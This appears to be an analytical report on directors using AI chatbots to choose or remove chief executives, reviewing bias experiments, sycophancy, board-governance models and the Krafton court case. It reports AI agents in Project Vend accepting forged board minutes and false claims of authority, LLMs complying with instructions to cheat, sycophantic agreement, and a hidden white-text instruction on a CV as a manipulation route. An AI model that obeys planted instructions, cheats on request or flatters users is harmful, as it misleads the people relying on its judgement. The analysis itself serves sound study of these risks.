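The researchers then used GPT-4o to simulate boards of five directors who all shared one attitude to AI. The boards voted on 154 short proposals, of which nearly half contained a fatal flaw such as an arithmetical inconsistency or a breach of regulations. Every board approved at least 97.5% of the sound proposals. The enthusiast boards also approved 86.5% of the flawed ones, compared with 77.0% for the neutral boards, 51.4% for the generalists and 14.9% for the sceptics. The enthusiast boards approved every flawed proposal to hand executive decisions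 to AI. Mao and colleagues warn of a loop in which AI systems select leaders who then give AI systems more power.

The loop is plausible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. GPT-4o was following written descriptions of each attitude, and the sceptics' description called human oversight non-negotiable, so it is unsurprising that the simulated sceptics checked proposals more carefully. Real boards contain people with different attitudes, who can change one another's minds.

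In the proposed remedy, the model scores skills, impact and professionalism separately, records the candidate's attitude to AI in a field that is left out of the total, and averages the three scores. With GPT-4o, this cut the enthusiast's advantage over the generalist from 81 to 14. However, the enthusiast's advantage over the sceptic fell only to 54, and the generalist's advantage over the sceptic rose from 13 to 63. When told to ignore attitudes to AI, GPT-4o switched from preferring the enthusiast over the neutral user to preferring the neutral user even more strongly. Telling it to act as a human recruitment expert changed little. Separate scores are still a good idea, for the same reason that fixed weights are, but a board should test whether an instruction has removed a bias.

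### When one memo dominates the file

Succession files often include advice from people with strong views, such as the board's chair or the departing chief executive. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle conflicting advice. Each model played the chief executive of an invented company and had to move resources between its business units. It received recommendations from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who had different information and priorities. A program scored each plan on whether it balanced the advice, moved a suitable amount, took account of earlier decisions and obeyed the company's constraints.

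Five models each worked through 13 scenarios once. Their average scores out of 100 were 73.86 for Gemma 4 27B, 71.90 for GPT-OSS-20B, 67.17 for Qwen-Plus, 65.82 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 63.87 for Nemotron Nano 9B. Most plans obeyed the formal constraints. The most common fault, in 21 of the 65 plans, was moving too little. The ranking deserves little weight because the overall score is supposed to be the simple average of four parts, but Gemma's parts average 78.25 and GPT-OSS's 78.5, which would reverse the top two. No human executives attempted the scenarios for comparison, and all five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

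One case is directly relevant to a board's file. A company with heavy debts and 8.2 months of cash had a promising platform business. The head of marketing wanted to move 20% to 25% of the company's resources, mostly to the platform, before demand passed. The head of finance warned that a large shift could prompt lenders to review their terms, and the head of technology said the platform could absorb only six more percentage points for now. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, adopting the marketing argument almost entirely, and scored 54. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. Dai and colleagues call Claude's result single-adviser capture. The case shows that this can happen, but they do not report how often it did.

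Suppose the chair writes a six-page memo favouring the internal candidate and the other directors contribute a paragraph each. A chatbot may turn the chair's argument into a neutral-sounding recommendation, which the other directors may mistake for an independent opinion. The board would then be counting the chair's view twice. The board can check for this by asking the question again without the memo, and then with an equally long memo for the other finalist. If the recommendation changes with the memo, the board has learned little about the candidates from it.

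Models can do very well at simpler decisions. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people on three laboratory tasks. All five beat the people at learning which decks of cards paid best over time. Results were more mixed on a betting task, where Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than the people and the models generally adjusted their bets less as the odds changed. But the card task gave the player a result after every choice, and a board choosing a chief executive doesn't get that feedback.

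### Sycophancy and false authority

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want. One cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement. A director who writes "I'm leaning towards Okafor but want to be sure" has shown the chatbot which answer they would like. If a colleague who prefers the other finalist asks the same chatbot, each director may arrive at the meeting more confident in their own choice. The risk is greater when the user already has a goal, as the chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton did when he used a chatbot to plan the removal of a subsidiary's chief executive.

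The same weakness makes AI systems easier to manipulate. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) provides some of the clearest examples. An AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It first used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods at a loss, though Anthropic thought most of its failures had clear remedies. In the second phase, it used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools and a second agent as its chief executive, and the shop's finances improved considerably.

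Claudius still accepted a false claim about who was in charge. When employees voted on a name for the new chief executive agent, someone suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee said, without offering any evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed them. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested "Big Dawg". Claudius confused the vote on a name with an election and announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, so the people running the experiment had to step in.

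The second agent, eventually named Seymour Cash, was a weak safeguard. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes the agent's blind spots partly to both agents running on the same model, and suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems. A board that uses one chatbot to check another should find out whether they share a model.

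In December 2025, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) described a version of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom that gave away a PlayStation, ordered a live fish and lost hundreds of dollars. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, a reporter staged a boardroom coup. She showed Claudius a document supposedly proving that the business was a Delaware company whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees, along with forged minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's powers of approval and all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed the coup with Claudius and accepted it, and everything became free.

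Anthropic had invited the journalists to test the system, so these episodes don't show how often such agents fail in normal use. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the business had led to AI-run stores and cafés by June 2026, but that expansion doesn't show that newer models would recognise forged minutes.

A chatbot receives instructions and evidence as parts of the same text and can mistake one for the other. Someone supporting a candidate could add a note to the file stating that the nominating committee had already ruled out outsiders, or hide an instruction to the chatbot in white type on a CV. A person should therefore confirm where each document came from before giving it to the chatbot. An AI agent involved in the search should also not be able to change the shortlist or contact candidates because of a document alone.

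### A consistency test

A board can measure how much irrelevant changes affect a chatbot's answer. Suppose a nominating committee has two finalists, A and B. It asks the same question 200 times, each time in a new conversation, and puts A's file first in half of them. These results are invented:

| | Runs choosing A | Runs choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 70 | 30 |
| A listed second | 50 | 50 |

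The order of the files changes A's share of recommendations by 20 percentage points. A director who asked once with A first would have a 70% chance of seeing A recommended, while a colleague who uploaded A second would have a 50% chance. In Rozado's experiment, the equivalent difference is 27 points (63.5% versus 36.5%).

Some of the 20 points could be chance. The standard error of the difference is:

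√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.068

The 95% range, about two standard errors either side, is roughly 7 to 33 points, so order almost certainly has some effect. Averaging the two orders gives A 60%, with a range of about 53% to 67%. The chatbot therefore leans towards A once order is balanced, but A's share is only 10 points above an even split, and order can move it by as much in either direction.

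The 60% describes the chatbot's answers, not A's chance of being the better chief executive. More runs would only give a more precise measure of how often the chatbot chooses A. It could choose A every time and still be wrong, for example because it always penalises B's caution about AI.

The committee can test other details the same way, changing one at a time. It could remove the chair's memo, rewrite both files in the same style, or state a preference for A in half the runs and for B in the other half. Four finalists can be ordered in 24 ways, but the committee only needs to rotate the files so that each appears equally often in each position. If an irrelevant change reverses the result, the board should treat the chatbot as having made no recommendation. Directors should agree on this rule before they see any answers, or they may keep testing until their favourite wins. Some places legally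 require employers to test hiring software for bias, but boards elsewhere also have good reason to run these checks.

### Many boards, one model

A chatbot could pass such a test at one company and still cause harm if many companies relied on it. Suppose ten boards consider the same able candidate, and each has an 80% chance of rejecting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so she will probably get at least one offer. If they all follow the same model's recommendation, and there is an 80% chance that it is against her, the chance that all ten reject her is 80%. No board would notice the difference, because each is as likely to reject her as before.

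In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for this effect in ten openly available models from different developers. They had the models choose between pairs of applicants in 76 graduate occupations, and varied the race, gender and age that one profile suggested. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person in fewer than half of their runs. They also tested earlier versions of the models, from before developers trained them to follow instructions and give better answers. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% with the earlier versions to 17.3% with the finished ones.

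Part of that increase is welcome, because the finished models gave more weight to how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job, and good judges should agree about a weaker applicant. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older people after the later training. Among the finished models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants who appeared to be between 45 and 58 and 14.5% for those who appeared to be between 22 and 35. Most candidates for chief executive would be in the older group, so the study can't show how a model would compare a finalist of 50 with one of 58. It does show that models from different developers can share a bias, so switching to another company's chatbot may not help.

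Human boards also follow fashions and hire the same search firms, but their prejudices have varied more. Bone and colleagues point to an earlier field experiment in which discrimination differed widely between large American employers, so an applicant whom one company treated unfairly could still do well at another. Candidates for chief executive get fewer second chances because large companies make so few appointments each year. A few search firms using the same model could also screen out the same people before any board saw their names.

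Shared mistakes would also be harder to discover. A board that turns down a good candidate may eventually learn of its error from her record at another company, but she will have no such record if every board turns her down.

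## What happens when directors take an AI system's advice

How much a chatbot's answer helps or harms the choice of a chief executive depends on whether the directors notice any bias in it and whether they follow good advice. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which directors chose a chief executive with and without an AI system's advice. The evidence comes from other business decisions, a laboratory game, an economic model, and surveys mostly from companies that sell software to boards.

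### How boards use AI now

Most directors now seem to use AI in some form for board work. OnBoard (2026) surveyed 531 governance professionals and found that 92% of the directors among them used it, up from 69% of directors in its survey a year earlier. It also found that 63% of boards had no formal AI policy. OnBoard sells board software, so the people who answer its surveys may be keener on software than directors in general.

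Researchers at the business school INSEAD found much less use two years earlier. Between June and September 2024 they spoke with more than 50 chairs, vice chairs and committee heads from companies such as Nestlé and Shell, and very few used AI in their board work. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes some exceptions. A Swiss chair ran his board papers through ChatGPT to generate questions before meetings. An Austrian chair had a model simulate outcomes of a proposed acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. None of the examples involved choosing a chief executive. The article also advertises INSEAD's own course on AI for boards.

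Board Intelligence, a London company that sells software and advice to boards, surveyed 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, all at organisations with revenues above £50 million. Birchall reports that 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should go on making as AI improves. Chandler (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, adds that another 34% had discussed AI without formally proposing changes and 15% had left any action to management. Chandler describes the 49% as having reached the implementation stage, which seems too strong, since a board that reviews the question may decide to delegate nothing to AI. The company's announcement, Pantelides (2026), *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, reports that 84%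 had discussed which decisions people should lead and which AI should lead, about the sum of the first two groups.

The published figures don't separate the choice of a chief executive from other decisions. The closest evidence comes from Megan Pantelides, a senior director at Board Intelligence, who told Chandler that boards are mostly unwilling to delegate decisions about leadership, strategy and takeovers, and that they are right. Her remark carries some weight because her company would presumably gain from wider use of AI in boardrooms, but it is an opinion, not a survey result.

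The best-known corporate user is Lloyds Banking Group, which in April 2026 became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work. Executives and directors use the agent, built by Board Intelligence, to go through confidential papers, plan agendas and look for bias in their reasoning. ScotlandIS's *Lloyds Banking Group becomes first FTSE 100 firm to bring AI into the boardroom* lists its subjects as cybersecurity, sustainability, financial analysis, and mergers and acquisitions, but not appointments. Lloyds was cautious, telling Retail Banker International that it was "trialling" tools to help people prepare for discussions. On the ladder of roles, these uses belong mostly to the clerk and the analyst, and slightly to the critic.

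Directors learn about AI largely from the managers they oversee. Of the 69 people who answered a question on this in Deloitte's survey *Board use of AI*, 77% said management had briefed the board on AI in the past six months, while 26% had heard from outside experts.

### Forecasting a share price

In the most relevant experiment on executives who take a chatbot's advice, about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, the maker of AI chips (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025, *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*). According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each participant looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to talk it over in small groups and the rest to consult ChatGPT without speaking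 to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

The two groups began with similar expectations. After consulting ChatGPT, participants raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, and the discussion groups became less likely to. A month later, the second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than the first in the ChatGPT group and more accurate in the discussion groups.

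Participants were randomly assigned to consult either ChatGPT or colleagues, so the consultations fairly clearly caused the shifts. The finding about accuracy is weaker because everyone forecast Nvidia's price on the same date, which gave only one outcome to test against. If the price had soared that month, the same optimism would have looked like insight. One group used ChatGPT alone while the other talked with colleagues, so some of the gap between them may come from working alone. No group had both ChatGPT and colleagues, as a board would. The version of ChatGPT they used also lacked live market data.

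For a board, the direction of the shift matters more than its size. Each executive talked to ChatGPT separately, yet on average they moved the same way. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, suggest why. Individual shares' returns tend to reverse, but the language models they tested predicted that trends would continue. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic and their ranges too narrow, and their tendency to extend trends was hard to remove. People also tend to extend trends, so a chatbot may reinforce a mistake that directors were already inclined to make.

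Suppose a division's profits have grown for four years under a finalist, partly because demand was strong. A chatbot that extends the trend will overrate her, and it may do so for every director who asks. Nobody appears to have tested whether chatbots evaluate candidates this way.

### AI in the meeting

Another experiment was much more favourable to AI. In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School compared six boards of executives with one board of chatbots, all discussing the same business case. Human experts and AI assessors rated their work on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision, the use of facts and the performance of the chair. The AI board did better on almost all of them. Some assessors, quoted by Stefan Stern in *Aye, robot* (2026), thought the executives had made little use of the papers and had circled around the options,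 while the chatbots cited figures and resolved discrepancies between documents as they went. The AI board did worse on the informal and personal side of governance.

These ratings measure how well the boards deliberated, and a well-argued decision can still fail. There was also only one AI board. AI assessors may favour text written by AI, as models do when they assess résumés, although the human experts agreed with them on decision quality. Part-time directors often lack the time to read everything, and software probably reads a 200-page file more thoroughly. But choosing a chief executive depends more on the personal side, where the AI board was weakest.

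Neither experiment tested how managers and a chatbot work together on real decisions. Christian Stadler of Warwick Business School and Martin Reeves of the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, tried this at Giesswein, an Austrian wool sneaker maker with revenue of $85 million. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the researchers began in October 2023 and joined executive meetings over the course of a year. They tried three types of intervention, each in at least two variations. In the first, they gave GPT-4 the agenda, asked which questions the team should discuss, and shared the answers as each item came up. When the team considered moving all production to outside suppliers, the researchers also asked GPT-4 for arguments on both sides.

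The decisions were serious. Giesswein closed its Austrian factories, decided to sell a sewing plant in Slovakia and entered the American market. After each intervention, the researchers asked the two brothers who run the company how useful it had been. Nexthink's *AI in the Boardroom* (2025) reports that the AI helped by challenging established ways of thinking and speeding up research after meetings. It quotes the researchers' conclusion that AI was valuable "only with actively engaged management". Stadler and Reeves's *When AI Gets a Board Seat* attributes the AI's value mainly to its differences from people.

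Hayadan's *What happened when artificial intelligence was added to board meetings?* adds that the discussions slowed down and that the managers came to trust the AI more. A slower discussion is probably good when a team is about to close a factory. The growth in trust is harder to judge, because the managers may have learned when the advice was useful or may just have got used to it. There was no comparison group, and interviews with the owners can't show whether the decisions were better than they would have been without the AI.

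### Asking software for what one would not do oneself

The experiments described so far concern honest mistakes, but directors and executives may also use an AI system to get a result they would be embarrassed to ask a person for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this kind of delegation. In the basic task, participants watched ten private die rolls and reported the results. They earned from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6, so they could gain by lying. The first study assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting.

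| Who or what reported the rolls | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each report | 95% |
| Software following rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Software trained on examples | Which of three sets of examples to use, from honest to always reporting 6 | About 50% |
| Software pursuing a goal | A point on a dial from maximum accuracy to maximum profit | About 15% |

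A second study let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved much like the participants in the first study. Köbis and colleagues argue that people are discouraged from cheating because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that giving a vague instruction weakens this effect. Someone can turn a dial towards profit, for example, without having to say "report a six when I roll a two".

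A third study is closer to how directors use chatbots. Its 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, for a person or for a large language model. They classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, about the same share as in the rule-based condition and far less than in the dial condition. The researchers found no evidence that people asked software to cheat more often than they asked other people. But when told to cheat fully, GPT-4 overwhelmingly did so, while about half of the 975 people acting as agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved similarly to GPT-4. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

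All four models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Cheating for a few cents also differs from distorting an appointment that other directors will examine. But the contrast between the dial and the written rule applies quite directly to how a search is set up. With written rules, a chair who wants a younger chief executive would have to write "exclude anyone over 55", and colleagues might object. The same chair could instead ask software to find people with "long-term energy" and get the same list. A chatbot may also agree to write a one-sided report on a rival candidate that a search consultant might refuse to write. Krafton's chief executive, for example, got help from a chatbot.

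### A chief executive with a private adviser

Directors rely on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company, and therefore for much of the evidence on whether to keep that person. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2025) use a mathematical model, revised in August 2026, to study what happens to this information once the chief executive can consult AI in private. They do not test the model on data.

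The model has two periods. At the start, shareholders choose the board's independence, π, which is the probability that the board turns out to be tough, meaning it can dismiss the chief executive without loss to itself. Otherwise the board is weak and never dismisses anyone. The board then hires a chief executive of unknown ability.

The chief executive works to find a problem worth solving, such as a possible acquisition, and then tries to solve it. The chief executive's ability and the problem's difficulty are both random, so without AI the first attempt succeeds half the time. The chief executive then checks the answer. If it is wrong, asking the board for help gives a good chance of still solving the problem and earning a bonus, but it also reveals the failure. A chief executive who failed the first problem has only a one-in-three chance of solving the next one unaided, compared with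 one in two for a newcomer, so a tough board will dismiss anyone who asks for help.

Let *q* be the chance of success with the board's advice, *w* the bonus for success, and *B* the value the chief executive places on keeping the job. Before AI, one who has failed will ask the board only if

*qw* + (1 − π)*B* ≥ *B*

The left side is the expected bonus plus the chance of keeping the job after asking. The right side is the value of staying silent, with no bonus but a safe job. The condition simplifies to π ≤ *qw*/*B*. If the board is any more independent than that, the chief executive hides the failure and the directors learn nothing. Shareholders may therefore prefer a somewhat friendly board, because the chief executive will tell it about problems.

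Now suppose an AI system can solve the problem with probability *k*, which is lower than *q*. Staying silent is worth more than before, because the chief executive can consult the AI system and perhaps earn the bonus without confessing anything. The condition becomes

π ≤ (*q* − *k*)*w*/*B*

If the board stayed equally independent, chief executives in difficulty would stop coming to it. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, and chief executives who have failed keep their jobs more often. A safer job also means a smaller bonus is enough to make the chief executive work hard. The smaller bonus makes the board's better advice worth less, so the board's independence has to fall a little further.

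Ferreira and Li's graphs use values that illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates. They set *q* at 0.6, *k* at 0.2 and *B* at 0.048, where a solved problem is worth 1. Before AI, the bonus is 0.04 and independence is 0.6 × 0.04 / 0.048 = 50%. With AI, the bonus drops to 0.033 and independence to about 28%. Half of all chief executives fail the first problem, so the share dismissed falls from 25% to 14%. The company loses value because it keeps weaker leaders, and the chief executive gains nothing overall because lower pay cancels out the greater job security.

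Nobody in this version of the model ends up taking the AI system's advice, but its availability alone weakens the board. Once the board is friendly enough, a chief executive who has failed goes to the directors, as before, because their advice is better.

AI can also make the chief executive better at solving problems unaided. In the model, this raises the company's value but still leads to a less independent board. A more capable chief executive needs a smaller bonus to make the effort, which again reduces the reward for asking for help.

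### When the board has AI too

Directors could respond by using AI themselves, and Ferreira and Li consider two ways they might. In the first, AI makes the board a better adviser, for example by freeing time that directors spend on routine compliance. This raises *q*, so the chief executive has more to gain by asking for its advice, and shareholders can choose a more independent board. If *q* rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example, independence recovers from 28% to 35%, still well below the original 50%.

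But better AI would probably help the chief executive too. If *k* rises by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.3, the gap between the two sources of advice stays at 0.4. Independence then falls slightly, to about 26%, because the bonus has shrunk again. In this model, progress in AI makes boards more independent only if it improves the directors' advice considerably more than it improves the chief executive's alternatives.

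In the second case, AI helps the directors discover problems for themselves, perhaps by analysing market data about the company. Ferreira and Li find that this changes nothing, because shareholders have already chosen a board friendly enough for the chief executive to volunteer information about those problems. The result would differ if the board could prove that the chief executive had withheld something and write penalties for it into the contract, but Ferreira and Li assume it cannot.

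These conclusions depend heavily on several assumptions. The board acts as a single person, its members can solve any problem if they give it their time, and the company cannot stop the chief executive from using AI. A request for help always counts as a sign of weakness, though in a real company a chief executive who never consults the board may look more worrying than one who often does. Severance pay is also limited. Without a limit, shareholders could pay chief executives enough to admit their weakness and leave.

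The assumption that the board gives better advice than the AI system is the one most likely to fail as AI improves. If it fails, a chief executive in difficulty has no reason to ask the directors for advice. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed that AI could offer better counsel than at least one of their directors. This result doesn't show that they prefer AI to the whole board, but it suggests that many already see AI as an alternative source of advice.

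The model treats a new chief executive as a random draw, so it leaves out AI that helps the board find a better successor. Such a tool would make dismissal more valuable. By the model's logic, though, a modest improvement would not change which board the shareholders choose, because the chief executive's willingness to admit a failure is what limits the board's independence. Ferreira and Li say their argument extends to other settings in which someone must both work hard and report honestly. It should apply to a division head who hopes to be the next chief executive. A division head with a private adviser has less need to bring difficulties to the people who will decide on the promotion, so the board may know less about its internal candidates than it thinks when it chooses a successor.

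### The critic and automation bias

Boards that are leaning towards one finalist often need someone to argue against that person. Directors may hesitate to do it, especially if the chair or a large shareholder supports the favourite, or if the internal candidate is in the next room, but software has no career at stake. Birchall describes a director who asks AI to argue against every deal at a company that makes many acquisitions, and a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor. Brian Stafford, who runs the board software company Diligent, says this lets boards avoid "awkward" arguments because no director has to play devil's advocate.

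When an experienced director risks their own standing to object to a candidate, the objection is itself some evidence against the candidate. A chatbot will produce objections to anyone if asked, so only the content of its objections can be evidence. For example, "She has never raised capital in a falling market" is useful if the directors can check it and had overlooked it. A fair board would ask the chatbot for the strongest case against each finalist, not only the favourite, and would discard any point that nobody can trace to a fact.

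An AI critic may be especially useful with written material, because candidates use AI too. Ferreira and Li cite Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2024), who found that generative AI reduced the accuracy of screening by 4% to 9% as less qualified people used it to write like experts. A model could look for unsupported claims in a polished strategy paper, but it might also overrate the paper because it is well written.

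Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can bring any of these uses closer to letting the system decide. The effect depends on the task. In an experiment that BCG ran with GPT-4 in 2023, people who used it to develop product ideas did 40% better than those who worked without it, and they did best when they left its output unchanged. On a business problem outside the model's abilities, users did 23% worse than people without it. Accepting the output helps on one task and can do harm on another, and the output may look equally good in both. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models would presumably handle that problem better. But directors would still have to know whether the model is good at choosing a chief executive, and they get almost no feedback from which to learn this.

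AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Ferreira and Li describe experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which participants who could see an AI system's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know", answered less accurately and became much more confident. A nominating committee is sometimes right to conclude that it doesn't know enough about either finalist, and this usually leads to another interview or a few more calls to former colleagues. An AI system's fluent comparison of their files may make that step seem unnecessary.

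INSEAD Knowledge describes a Finnish chair who had ChatGPT review the results of a two-day strategy retreat. ChatGPT's recommendations matched the board's, which made the board more confident in both its strategy and the tool. If the model had read the board's conclusions, however, its agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Disagreement was more useful to a Dutch chair, who asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to re-examine four of her board's conclusions. It confirmed three, and the directors debated the fourth again.

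Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers warned in Birchall's article that AI could become a new source of groupthink. Relying on the same AI could make a board's decisions worse even if its advice is better than each director's own judgement. Suppose nine directors choose between two finalists, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one, independently of the others. A majority will be right about 73% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If all nine instead follow a chatbot that is right 65% of the time, each director is more likely to be right than before, but the board is right only 65% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes.

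Real directors are not independent, because they read the same papers and listen to the same chair. A board without AI would therefore do worse than 73%, and a sufficiently accurate chatbot would beat it. But the calculation shows why a board could become less accurate by replacing its directors' separate judgements with one source. Using the same chatbot only to raise objections would do less harm, because directors would still reach their own conclusions instead of all receiving the same recommendation. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock. This goes well beyond raising objections, since the AI system's view then settles the question.

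Whether directors consult AI or each other first probably matters too. Çelebi's article suggests asking AI for a first assessment and then having people debate it. That at least includes discussion with colleagues, which is what improved the forecasts in the Nvidia experiment. But directors who have all read the same assessment may start the debate with similar views. The Nvidia experiment didn't test either order, but it seems safer for each director to write down a ranking, discuss it with the others, and only then ask the chatbot what they have missed.

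Capgemini, a consultancy, reports a five-month experiment in which 60 managers from 12 companies worked in teams with ChatGPT. It recommends that teams write their questions to the chatbot together and stop to judge the answers during the meeting. On a board, this would also let everyone see when a doubt about a finalist comes from a single source. If nine directors consult the same chatbot at home, several may arrive with the same doubt and take their agreement as confirmation.

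## A chief executive removed with a chatbot's plan

In July 2025 the South Korean games company Krafton dismissed the chief executive of one of its subsidiaries. Krafton's own chief executive, Changhan Kim, had used ChatGPT to plan how to take control of that business. The dispute went to trial in Delaware's Court of Chancery, and Vice Chancellor Lori Will set out the facts in her opinion of 16 March 2026, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*. Krafton owned the subsidiary outright, so its position differed from that of an independent board choosing a leader. But few other cases show in such detail how a chatbot's advice can contribute to the removal of a chief executive.

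### The purchase and the forecast

Krafton is best known for the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. In October 2021 it bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised up to $250 million more if the studio sold enough, an arrangement called an earnout. The amount depended on revenue in the studio's best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025, and the sellers could extend that period by six months:

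payment = 3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to $250 million

Revenue of about $150 million would therefore earn the full amount.

Sellers who accept an earnout risk the new owner holding back a product to avoid paying. The contract therefore left operational control of the studio, including the timing of its launches, with the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and with Ted Gill, who managed the business and later became chief executive. They would keep that control as long as any one of them still worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which the contract limited to serious misconduct such as fraud, intentional dishonesty or a felony. If one of them resigned, the revenue in the formula would fall by only $1 million, which would cut the payment by about $3 million.

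By May 2025 the studio was preparing to sell *Subnautica 2* in early access that August, which would let players buy the unfinished game and comment while development continued. Krafton's finance team forecast that the launch would trigger a payment of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Its analysis put the studio's value at only about $93.5 million. Kim had led the purchase of the studio and thought Krafton had paid too much. He told a colleague that a registered director would even breach fiduciary duty by being a "pushover".

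### From a warning to a plan

Kim was considering dismissals before he asked ChatGPT about the earnout. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing the leaders for cause would probably not cancel the payment if the game met its sales target. She said Krafton would gain little beyond punishing them, and would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

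Kim then asked ChatGPT, and told Park it was starting to answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, which was in line with her warning. "Starting" may mean that earlier replies had been more hopeful, but nobody can check because Kim deleted the conversation. He complained to Park that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around".

Kim kept pursuing the idea. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or else take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, the chatbot produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which he sent to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month, and described three of them in detail.

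| What ChatGPT recommended | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Keep saying that quality and fans' trust come first, so that the dispute does not look like a large company against a small studio | Posted a message on the studio's websites saying it had asked the founders to lead the game again, and falsely adding that they were considering it |
| Lock down the right to publish on Steam (the main online shop for PC games) and on consoles, and access to the game's code | Took over the Steam publishing rights, so the studio could not release the game |
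| Prepare a legal defence, including memos on the contract and a log of all communications | Sent the founders a letter from its legal department demanding that they return to their old jobs, and collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films |

ChatGPT also recommended paying key staff to stay and combining pressure with incentives, so that moderates inside the studio would push for a compromise.

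The part of the strategy that Will quotes mentions finding replacements quickly if people resign or leave, but does not recommend dismissing anyone. She does not reproduce the document's roadmap for different scenarios, which may have covered dismissals. In the messages she quotes, it was Yoon who suggested the final step. On 27 June, after buyout talks had stalled, he wrote to Kim that it might be easier to "just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date."

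### The dismissals

On 1 July 2025 Krafton sent dismissal letters to Gill, Cleveland and McGuire. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release *Subnautica 2* too early. It also removed them from the studio's board, and the new board resolved that the game could not go into early access without a majority vote of the directors.

For a company that wanted to avoid the earnout, this resolution was probably more useful than the dismissals. As Park had warned, removing the leaders would not cancel the payment, but delaying the game could reduce the revenue that counted towards it. The contract may also explain why Krafton dismissed Gill, since it gave him control of the launch as long as he worked at the studio. Krafton's executives had no complaints about his work, and in June Yoon had outlined a scenario in which he would stay.

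Krafton replaced Gill with Steve Papoutsis, who already ran another of its studios and would do the new job part-time. He had never played an Unknown Worlds game or managed an early access release. Nothing in Will's account suggests that ChatGPT chose him or compared him with anyone else. She also doesn't describe Kim asking ChatGPT how well Gill was running the studio, which is what a board would normally ask first. Kim's recorded questions were about the contract and the dispute, so the case is no evidence of whether a chatbot can judge a chief executive.

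### The ruling

Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued on 10 July for breach of contract. The court agreed to decide quickly whether the dismissals and the loss of control broke the agreement, and postponed the question of money. By the trial in November, Krafton no longer relied on the claim that the game wasn't ready. It argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement, that Gill had covered for them, and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data.

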